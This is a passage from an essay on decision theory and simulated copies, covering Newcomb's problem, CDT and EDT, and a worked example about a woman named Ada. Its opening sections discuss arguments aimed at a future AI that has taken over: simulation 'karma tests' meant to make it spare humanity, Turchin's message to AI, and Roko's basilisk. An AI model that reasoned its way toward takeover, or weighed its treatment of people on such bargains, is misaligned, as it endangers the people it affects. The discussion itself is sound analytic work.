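An AI that has taken over could also run simulations in which it rewards its younger self for ignoring humanity. It could use its whole universe for this, while humans who had kept control would use only a small part of theirs. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. An AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up ten of them to get Earth back, but people might, because Earth is worth more to them than ten other planets. That seems right if the AI cares about how many planets it gets. If it only considers how many simulations it might be in,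 whoever runs the most simulations will determine its choice.

### Karma tests

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* takes up Nelson's idea and addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, created to test whether it is benevolent to humans. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from April 2025, extends the idea to every powerful agent. In the post, simulators create beings who believe they rule their universe, and watch how they treat the weak. The simulators then give more resources in their own world to the kind beings than to the cruel ones.

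In one example, the rulers are a group of old ladies who have mastered magic. If the ladies torture anyone, the simulators secretly replace the victims with actors. After some years, the simulators tell the ladies that magic isn't real. Those who were merciful become rich, and the rest become ordinary citizens. The simulators may be in a test themselves, so they don't punish the cruel ones severely.

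An agent with overwhelming power could normally reason that nobody else was ever likely to win, so there is nobody to reward it for being kind. The post proposes to prevent this by having the simulators edit their subjects' reasoning. A simulated ruler could then find a false but convincing proof that rulers of its kind always win, so a real ruler who finds such a proof can't entirely trust it. The post doesn't claim that this is strong evidence of being in a test, but expresses the hope that it will persuade an AI to spend a billionth of the universe on the weak. If the universe has 10²² stars, that would be ten trillion stars.

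The calculation looks good for the weak at first. Suppose an AI gives one chance in a million to being in a test whose prize is worth as much as its whole universe. Kindness then brings it a millionth of a universe in expectation and costs it only a billionth. But if it gives the same chance to simulators who offer the same prize for *ruthlessness*, the two cancel out and it might as well save the billionth. So the argument depends on simulators who reward kindness being more common than simulators who reward the opposite, or at least on their offering more. (These odds are invented, and the post doesn't do the sum.)

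Matolcsi raised this problem in the comments, arguing that the simulators might be crystal people who want nobody to break any rocks, and that an AI that can't trust its own logic would know even less about what they want. The post's writer answered that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for everybody, and that creatures who love misery are unlikely to evolve. Matolcsi replied that beings from a world with a different logic might not have evolved at all, and that there might not be room for everybody if the AI had to include agents who don't exist yet. He thought it made more sense to start with trades between similar worlds, where each side can guess what the other wants.

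Another post from 2025, *Our Reality*, suggests a simulator with quite different motives. An AI with no interest in human welfare is simulating us to find out what sort of AI we will build, because it expects to meet similar AIs as it spreads through space and wants to know how large an army it needs. It wouldn't care how much its subjects suffered, and would probably end the simulation once it had its answer. The post presents the suffering in our world as evidence for this view, since many people would think it wrong to create a world like ours, but that suffering is also consistent with nobody simulating us.

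Simulators like these treat kind and cruel subjects alike, so they make kindness less likely to be rewarded, though still not a mistake. If they run 999 of every 1,000 simulations, the AI's chance of a prize falls from one in a million to one in a billion, which is only just enough to make up for what the AI gives up by being kind. A commenter on the karma post added that people who run such tests to save themselves from AI provide little evidence about civilizations that have nothing to fear. The post's writer replied that any group that might lose a conflict completely would have a similar motive. This seems the best support for the idea, because many simulators could once have been afraid of losing, even if few love justice.

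### Rewards, threats and the basilisk

Suppose one simulator offers an agent 10 for obeying and 0 for refusing, while another offers 0 for obeying and −10 for refusing. Obeying is better by 10 in both cases, so an agent who considers only the choice in front of her will obey both. But the cases differ if the simulators decide what to offer by predicting her response. If she is known to accept rewards, people who want something from her will offer them, and she ends up with 10 instead of 0. If she is known to refuse threats, nobody has a reason to threaten her, as with Ada's blackmailer, and she ends up with 0.

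To tell a threat from a reward, an agent has to know how it would have fared if the other party had ignored it. Nelson's plan is hard to classify because the simulated AI wouldn't have existed if he had ignored it. He notes that the AI might see the plan as coercion and either ignore it or retaliate. Matolcsi tries to avoid this by treating even an uncooperative AI well enough that it gains from having been created. For example, if the AI cares only about its own survival, he would give it a 50 percent chance of surviving if it spares humanity and up to 25 percent if it doesn't.

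Soares thought this might still count as a threat to an AI that cares about the *average* experience of all its copies. Suppose the real AI expects a payoff of 100 if it takes the Earth. The simulators add nine copies, who each get 10 if they refuse to cooperate. Each copy may be glad to exist, but the average falls from 100 to 19. Such an AI would have been better off if nobody had simulated it, so it has the usual reason to refuse to give in to the threat.

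The best-known punitive version is Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong member who described it in 2010. In it, a future AI punishes simulated copies of people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Once the AI exists, however, punishing them can't make it exist sooner. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* mentions in passing why the idea fails: the AI has no motive to follow through unless its targets can check whether it will, and they have no motive to check. Someone who refuses to give in to threats would ignore this one anyway.

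One LessWrong commenter gave a more personal reason for refusing. If someone threatened to torture simulated copies of her unless she gave in, she would answer "Bring on the torture!" She expected her copies to agree, since they would want the real one to win. In another member's numerical version, an agent who gives in loses 10 if she is real and gains 10 if she is a copy, while one who refuses gains 50 if real and loses 100 if a copy. If she is equally likely to be real or a copy, giving in is worth 0 on average and refusing −25, so she should give in. If outcomes for copies count only a thousandth as much, giving in is worth about −5 and refusing about +25. A simulator can't coerce people who think this way or reward them with a pleasant simulation.

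### What Ada could offer a stranger

Ada has no planets, but she may be able to offer a stranger, Boris, the treatment she wants from him. None of these writers discusses a bargain like this between two people, so what follows is worked out from their arguments. Suppose that either Ada or Boris will one day own the machine, with equal chances, and that the owner will run nine copies of the other's week. As before, if the runs are harsh, the owner gains 5 and each copy loses 10, and if they are kind, the owner loses 5 and each copy gains 10.

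During the week, a follower of SSA assigns credence 1/2 to being a future owner and 9/20 to being a copy. If Ada and Boris would both be kind, Ada can expect 1/2 × (−5) + 9/20 × 10, or +2. If both would be harsh, she can expect −2. Under SIA, the figures are about +7.7 and −7.7. Boris can expect the same, so both would like such an agreement.

But Ada gets nothing from being kind to Boris's copies unless it makes Boris kinder to hers. Let h be the increase in the probability that Boris is kind if Ada is someone who would keep her side of the bargain. By being kind, she loses 10 if she becomes the owner and gains 20h if she is a copy. The bargain is worth keeping if h is above 5/9 under SSA, or above 1/18 under SIA.

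Boris can check whether Ada would keep her promise more thoroughly than one human could normally check another's. He can let one of her copies live on until she believes that the machine is hers. He can then see what she chooses to do with nine simulated Borises, and stop before any of them exist. This is a small-scale version of Matolcsi's test. It also meets Soares's condition for a trade, because Boris's decision can depend on what Ada would really do.

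Ada can't check Boris this way, so she has to consider what reasons he would have to be kind. If he follows UDT, he has the same reason as an older Ada who follows it. If he thinks he may be in Ada's test of him, he has a selfish reason. Suppose that in the test she would treat him as he chose to treat her copies, and his choice would have no other consequences for him. Then he should be kind if his credence that he is in the test is above 1/3, as in the earlier case where the simulator stopped the run at the press of a button. But if he is selfish, certain that he is the original, and doesn't follow UDT or FDT, he will take the 5.

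With a man like Boris, Ada would do better to use money. She could leave a fund that pays 11 to anyone who gives her nine copies the pleasant life she wants for them, once an inspector has confirmed it. Boris would then get −5 + 11 = 6 from kind runs, more than the 5 he gets from harsh ones. The fund should pay for good lives, never merely for not hurting a copy. Otherwise people who have no other interest in Ada could create copies of her and demand money for leaving them alone. If the fund pays only for good lives, the worst these people can do is create more happy copies until the money runs out.

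A historian might care more about records than money. Ada could leave her diaries, letters and brain scan with a trustee, who would release them in stages as long as the copies already running were faring well. The historian would then honour the agreement to get the next batch. After the last batch he would have no such reason, so the trustee should keep something he badly wants until the copies have had the life Ada bargained for.

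## What causal decision theory can accept, 2024–2026

A fund or a stack of diaries can influence Boris whatever decision theory he follows, but it doesn't change Ada's reasoning. If she is selfish and follows CDT, she refuses to promise on the Wednesday of the copied week, but hopes that her original agreed to. Several writers think CDT has more to offer an agent in her position, because if she may be a simulation, she should take into account what her choice would cause if she were one. In Newcomb's problem, that is enough to make her take one box.

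### The chooser who may be the prediction

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson returned to his 2005 argument and called it the only justification for taking one box that makes sense to him. He points out that a person could base her choice on anything, even whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a reliable predictor might have to simulate her.

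Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she wants the real chooser to end up rich. On average, the million that she would secure as the simulation then outweighs the thousand that she would lose as the real chooser by

s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

At even odds this is $499,500, as in the earlier example. At 1 percent it is $9,010, and it stays positive as long as s is above 1/1001. So it is positive even if she thinks she is probably real, unless she is almost certain of it.

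Most predictors would make mistakes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider one who is right 75 percent of the time. In their example, he tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, he simulates the chooser and fills the box only if she takes just that box in the simulation. Judged in advance, taking one box has an expected value of $750,000, and taking both has an expected value of $251,000.

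Once the chooser is facing the boxes, she is in Sleeping Beauty's position, because there is one of her if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Her credence that she is the simulation is 1/4 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA. CDT favours taking only one box, by $249,250 under SSA and by about $332,667 under SIA.

The choice between the two rules starts to matter when the transparent box holds more, say $400,000. In advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $650,000, so the better plan is to take one. Under SIA, CDT also recommends one box, because 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 is about +$66,667. Under SSA the sum is 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 400,000, or −$50,000, so she takes both. The SIA figure also matches the plan's $100,000 advantage, since there are 1.5 choosers on average and 1.5 × $66,667 is $100,000.

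Cooper and colleagues call the SIA rule Generalised Thirding. Under this rule, an agent's credence that she is in a given situation is the expected number of times it occurs, divided by the expected number of times that she or a copy has to choose in any situation. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if the only things in a problem that depend on the agent are exact copies of her, a follower of CDT who uses this rule can always accept the best plan made in advance.

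### How far the result extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same is true when the link is looser, as it is with a twin or an erratic predictor. They describe the link as a function from the agent's policy (the probability with which she takes each act) to the other party's policy. Sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results sometimes reproduces this function. She can then regard every sample as a simulation that she might be. This works exactly when the function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients.

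Their example is about twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can keep quiet or testify against the other. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and she counts as having kept quiet only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both keep quiet, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify, and 0 if only Theodora testifies. Dorothea expects Theodora to follow her lead but to waver more. Dorothea's beliefs fit a model in which Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea before each decision and, five times out of six, does what most of them did. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7.

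CDT accepts a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Dorothea has three such policies: always testifying, keeping quiet with a probability of about 36 percent, and keeping quiet with a probability of about 88 percent. The 88 percent policy is her best option, worth about 2.19 to her in advance. Always testifying is worth 2.08, and the 36 percent policy is the worst of all her options, at about 1.68. CDT accepts the 36 percent policy because her possible gain as a simulation exactly balances her loss as herself, which leaves her indifferent. So CDT can accept the best policy, but doesn't require her to choose it over the other two.

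Many functions aren't polynomials, but simulation models can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. As the approximation improves, at least one policy that CDT accepts in each model approaches the best plans. If the function is also differentiable, the agent can use a broader rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which needs no simulations. Under this rule, the more sharply something's behaviour responds to small changes in her policy, the more credence she gives to being that thing. CDT with this rule always accepts the best plan, but again it may also accept worse ones.

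The result doesn't cover functions with jumps, such as a predictor who fills the box if the chance of one-boxing is at least 90 percent and otherwise leaves it empty. Cooper and colleagues prove that when jumps are possible, there is a problem whose best plan CDT can't accept under any sensible rule for self-locating belief. A sensible rule must give some credence to being any exact copy who might exist, treat one's own act as that copy's act, and give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. The proofs for smooth functions also assume that the parties randomize independently each time they choose.

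The "best plan" is also the plan that EDT would make in advance. If a predictor worked from the agent's genes, a CDT agent who made her own plan at any time after birth would plan to take both boxes, leaving aside any doubt about whether she was simulated, and she could fairly say that nobody had shown her how to carry out a plan of her own.

The most important assumption for Ada is in the set-up, where each problem has a single payoff that arrives at the end and every chooser wants it to be large. The simulated Dorothea wants the real Dorothea to get a short sentence, and the framework does not allow for a simulation who wants something for herself.

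### A simulation who doesn't care

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) takes up that possibility. Neal, a statistician who had made the simulation argument himself in 2006, thinks the right choice depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor goes by categories, knowing for example that philosophy graduate students nearly always take both boxes, the chooser should take both too, because leaving money behind can't change whatever common cause links her to other people in her category. But Neal doesn't think a predictor could be right 99.99 percent of the time by using categories. It would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail, and on a functionalist view of the mind the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it wasn't the real person.

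In that case CDT favours taking one box by $499,500, however accurate the simulation is. EDT favours it by $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, which is nearly twice as much if he is almost always right. Neal explains the difference by noting that two people are making this choice, and CDT counts the effect of only one of them.

All this assumes, as Aaronson's version did, that the simulation cares about the real chooser. Neal says that someone who wouldn't care about the real chooser if she were simulated should choose as though she were certainly real. Under CDT she therefore takes both boxes, however likely she thinks it is that she is simulated.

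Even slight concern for the real chooser changes this. If the simulation values a dollar for the real chooser at a fraction a of a dollar for itself, then at even odds one box is better when a × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, or when a is more than a thousandth. Neal finds complete indifference bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure which one it is. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very much like her, would have no reason to care about her own future.

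A selfish person can reply that she expects to *have* tomorrow's experiences, whereas a simulation that is about to end doesn't expect to have the real chooser's. If Ada, on the Sunday before the scan, counted only the woman getting up from the scanner as her future self, she was making this kind of distinction. It may be a poor distinction, but many people would make it.

Neal also works through a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If the chooser is certain that the others will take one box, her own choice as a simulation changes nothing. Taking one box could then only lose her the thousand, if she is real, so under CDT she should take both. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98 percent, which leaves a small chance that the other two simulations split and hers decides. This policy yields an average of eight cents more than the million.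 By the same formula, someone who is certain that her other selves will all take both boxes should take both herself, so here too a chooser who follows CDT can settle on a bad policy.

### Ada's promise runs the other way

Suspecting that she is a copy doesn't give a selfish Ada a reason to promise, because a copy's promise causes nothing. Only the original's choice affects the copies, whereas in Newcomb's problem the copy's choice affects the original. As Ada becomes more certain that she is a copy, her expected loss from promising shrinks towards zero, but it never becomes a gain.

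If Ada wanted what was best for all ten women together, her problem would fit Cooper and colleagues' framework. Under SIA she has a 1/11 chance of being the original with copies, and in that case her promise would cause a total gain of 85 compared with running nothing. The promise would therefore be worth about 7.7 to her, the same as it was to a selfish follower of EDT. But the new theorems add little here, because with those preferences she would promise under CDT anyway. Ada's selfishness is what stops her from promising, and no rule for self-locating belief removes it.

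Some choices about copies do have Newcomb's structure. The company that leases machines only to customers it expects to be kind might test Ada by simulating her at the controls. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real customer or the simulation. If she is the real customer, she loses 10 by being kind. If she is the simulation, her kindness causes the company to lease the machine to the real Ada, who gains 20 from its other uses and, if she is kind too, spends 5 on her copies. If Ada follows CDT and expects the real Ada to be kind, she will be kind only if she values the real Ada's welfare more than two-thirds as much as her own (10/15). A thousandth was enough in Newcomb's problem because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the other box.

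Neal's doubts about exact simulation also apply to Ada. Physics rules out a perfect copy of a quantum state, and he expects that even a very good simulation of some people would quite often choose differently from the original. This weakens EDT's reason for promising, which depends on the copy and the original choosing alike. The selfish CDT calculation doesn't depend on that, so it is unaffected.

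### A simulator who responds to the copy

CDT gives a different answer if a copy's promise does cause something. Suppose that the older Ada, in keeping her own promise, gives the pleasant life only to copies who made the promise themselves. Any copy who didn't gets 0, because her run ends with the week. Let r be the younger Ada's credence, if she is a copy, that the machine works this way. As before, the promise loses her 5 if she is the original with copies. If she is a copy, it now gains her 10r on average. Under SSA it is worth

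1/20 × (−5) + 9/20 × 10r = 4.5r − 0.25

and under SIA it is worth (90r − 5)/11. Both are positive when r is above 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. If she is certain that the machine works this way, the promise is worth 4.25 or about 7.7, exactly what it was worth under EDT. A selfish follower of CDT then promises for a perfectly ordinary reason.

The older Ada applies the rule only if she promised on that Wednesday. If she did and the copied week is exact, all nine copies promised too, so the rule's seemingly harsh treatment of copies who don't promise affects none of them.

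But r depends on what the original did. An older Ada who never promised has no reason to pay for anyone's pleasant life. So the younger Ada promises if she is confident that her original promised and set up the rule, and declines if she is confident that her original didn't. Either belief turns out to be true, because her original held it too. CDT accepts both outcomes and gives her no way to get from the bad one to the good one.

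A simulator with her own money could break the circle. She might reward any copy who promised, whatever the original had done, and Ada's confidence in her original would no longer matter. It is less clear why a stranger would do this. She would be rewarding the copy for a promise about a machine that the copy may never own. Followers of CDT who had heard of the reward would promise just to get it, so she would learn little about who was kind. Ada would also have to allow for simulators who reward copies for *refusing* to promise. If both kinds offer the same prize, r is the probability of the first kind minus the probability of the second, and a difference of 5.6 percentage points is a lot to claim about simulators nobody has met.

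### When Ada isn't sure which theory is right

So far Ada has been certain of one decision theory or another, but philosophers have disagreed about which is right for more than fifty years. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that someone who is unsure should often act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

Their main case replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The first box contains one dose. The second contains ten if a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and otherwise none. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life. Suppose the chooser is 99 percent confident in CDT and 1 percent in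 EDT, and weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it. The weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088, for taking only the second box and 0.99 for taking both. EDT's stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as large for her to take only the second box.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the size of the world supplies the missing factor. Many other people, now or in the future, may face similar choices and reason about them similarly. If her taking one box makes each of them just 1 percent more likely to do the same, then 1,025 such people are enough, because 1 + 1,025 × 0.01 is 11.25. CDT's stakes stay the same, since she has no effect on any of them. One estimate the paper cites is that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) goes further and suggests that such a wager may exist for anyone with nonzero credence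 in EDT.

These other people could also lower the stakes for EDT. In one of the paper's examples, the chooser is playing for charity and has an evil twin who makes the same choice. His winnings are half the size of hers, and he gives them to a cause that undoes her good work. EDT's stakes then fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's remain at $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because a person whose choice is linked to one other person's is probably linked to a great many others'.

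The wager assumes that Ada is altruistic. The 1,025 strangers raise the stakes only because she cares about the lives they save. They don't raise the stakes for a selfish Ada, because nothing that happens to their copies improves her own week or the years after it.

But a selfish Ada doesn't need them. On Wednesday, under SSA, her promise is worth +4.25 by EDT and −0.25 by CDT, so the stakes are already 17 to 1 for her alone. If she hedges between the two theories and her credence in EDT is e, she should promise when 4.25e > 0.25(1 − e), or e > 1/18. SIA gives the same threshold. The threshold was also 1/18 for her credence in a simulator who responds, and for how much a follower of CDT must care about her copies to promise. All three thresholds equal 5/90, the original's loss divided by what the nine copies stand to gain.

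The copies she might be therefore play the same role as the strangers in the original argument. With ninety copies and the same loss of 5, a credence in EDT of about 0.6 percent would be enough. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of copies, though, the threshold would stay at 1/18 however many she ran.

All of this depends on whether people ought to hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with a case in which one box is certainly empty and the other may hold a million. CDT is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, and EDT favours taking one, so taking both seems foolish even for someone 90 percent confident in CDT. In their own study, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT. They concede that the question is open. A person who is unsure how to choose may also be unsure how to hedge, then unsure how to settle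 that, and so on without end. If Ada follows whichever theory she finds most probable, and that is CDT, she still declines.

Making Ada altruistic doesn't save the original form of the wager. If she values a copy's welfare at more than 1/18 of her own, CDT and EDT both recommend promising, so there is no disagreement to hedge. The distant copies matter only if she cares about copies less than that, but still somewhat. CDT then recommends against promising, but under EDT her promise is good news about a great many distant copies. She cares only a little about each, but enough of them could determine whether she should promise.

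Hedging between EDT and CDT does not help the selfish older Ada at the controls, who is certain that she is the original. Under both theories she should run the copies harshly, since that is better for her by 10. MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument also covers uncertainty between CDT and FDT, so she might hedge with FDT or UDT instead. Judged from Wednesday, the kind policy was better by 17 if the copies were going to exist, or by 8.5 after allowing for the even chance that they weren't. Using the first figure, she should keep her promise if her credence in such a theory is above 37 percent (10/27); using the second, the threshold is 54 percent (10/18.5). Nobody has settled which figure to use. EDT and CDT are easy to compare in the paper because both take the value of each outcome from the same person, but the meaning of "what is good for me" has changed for Ada since Wednesday.
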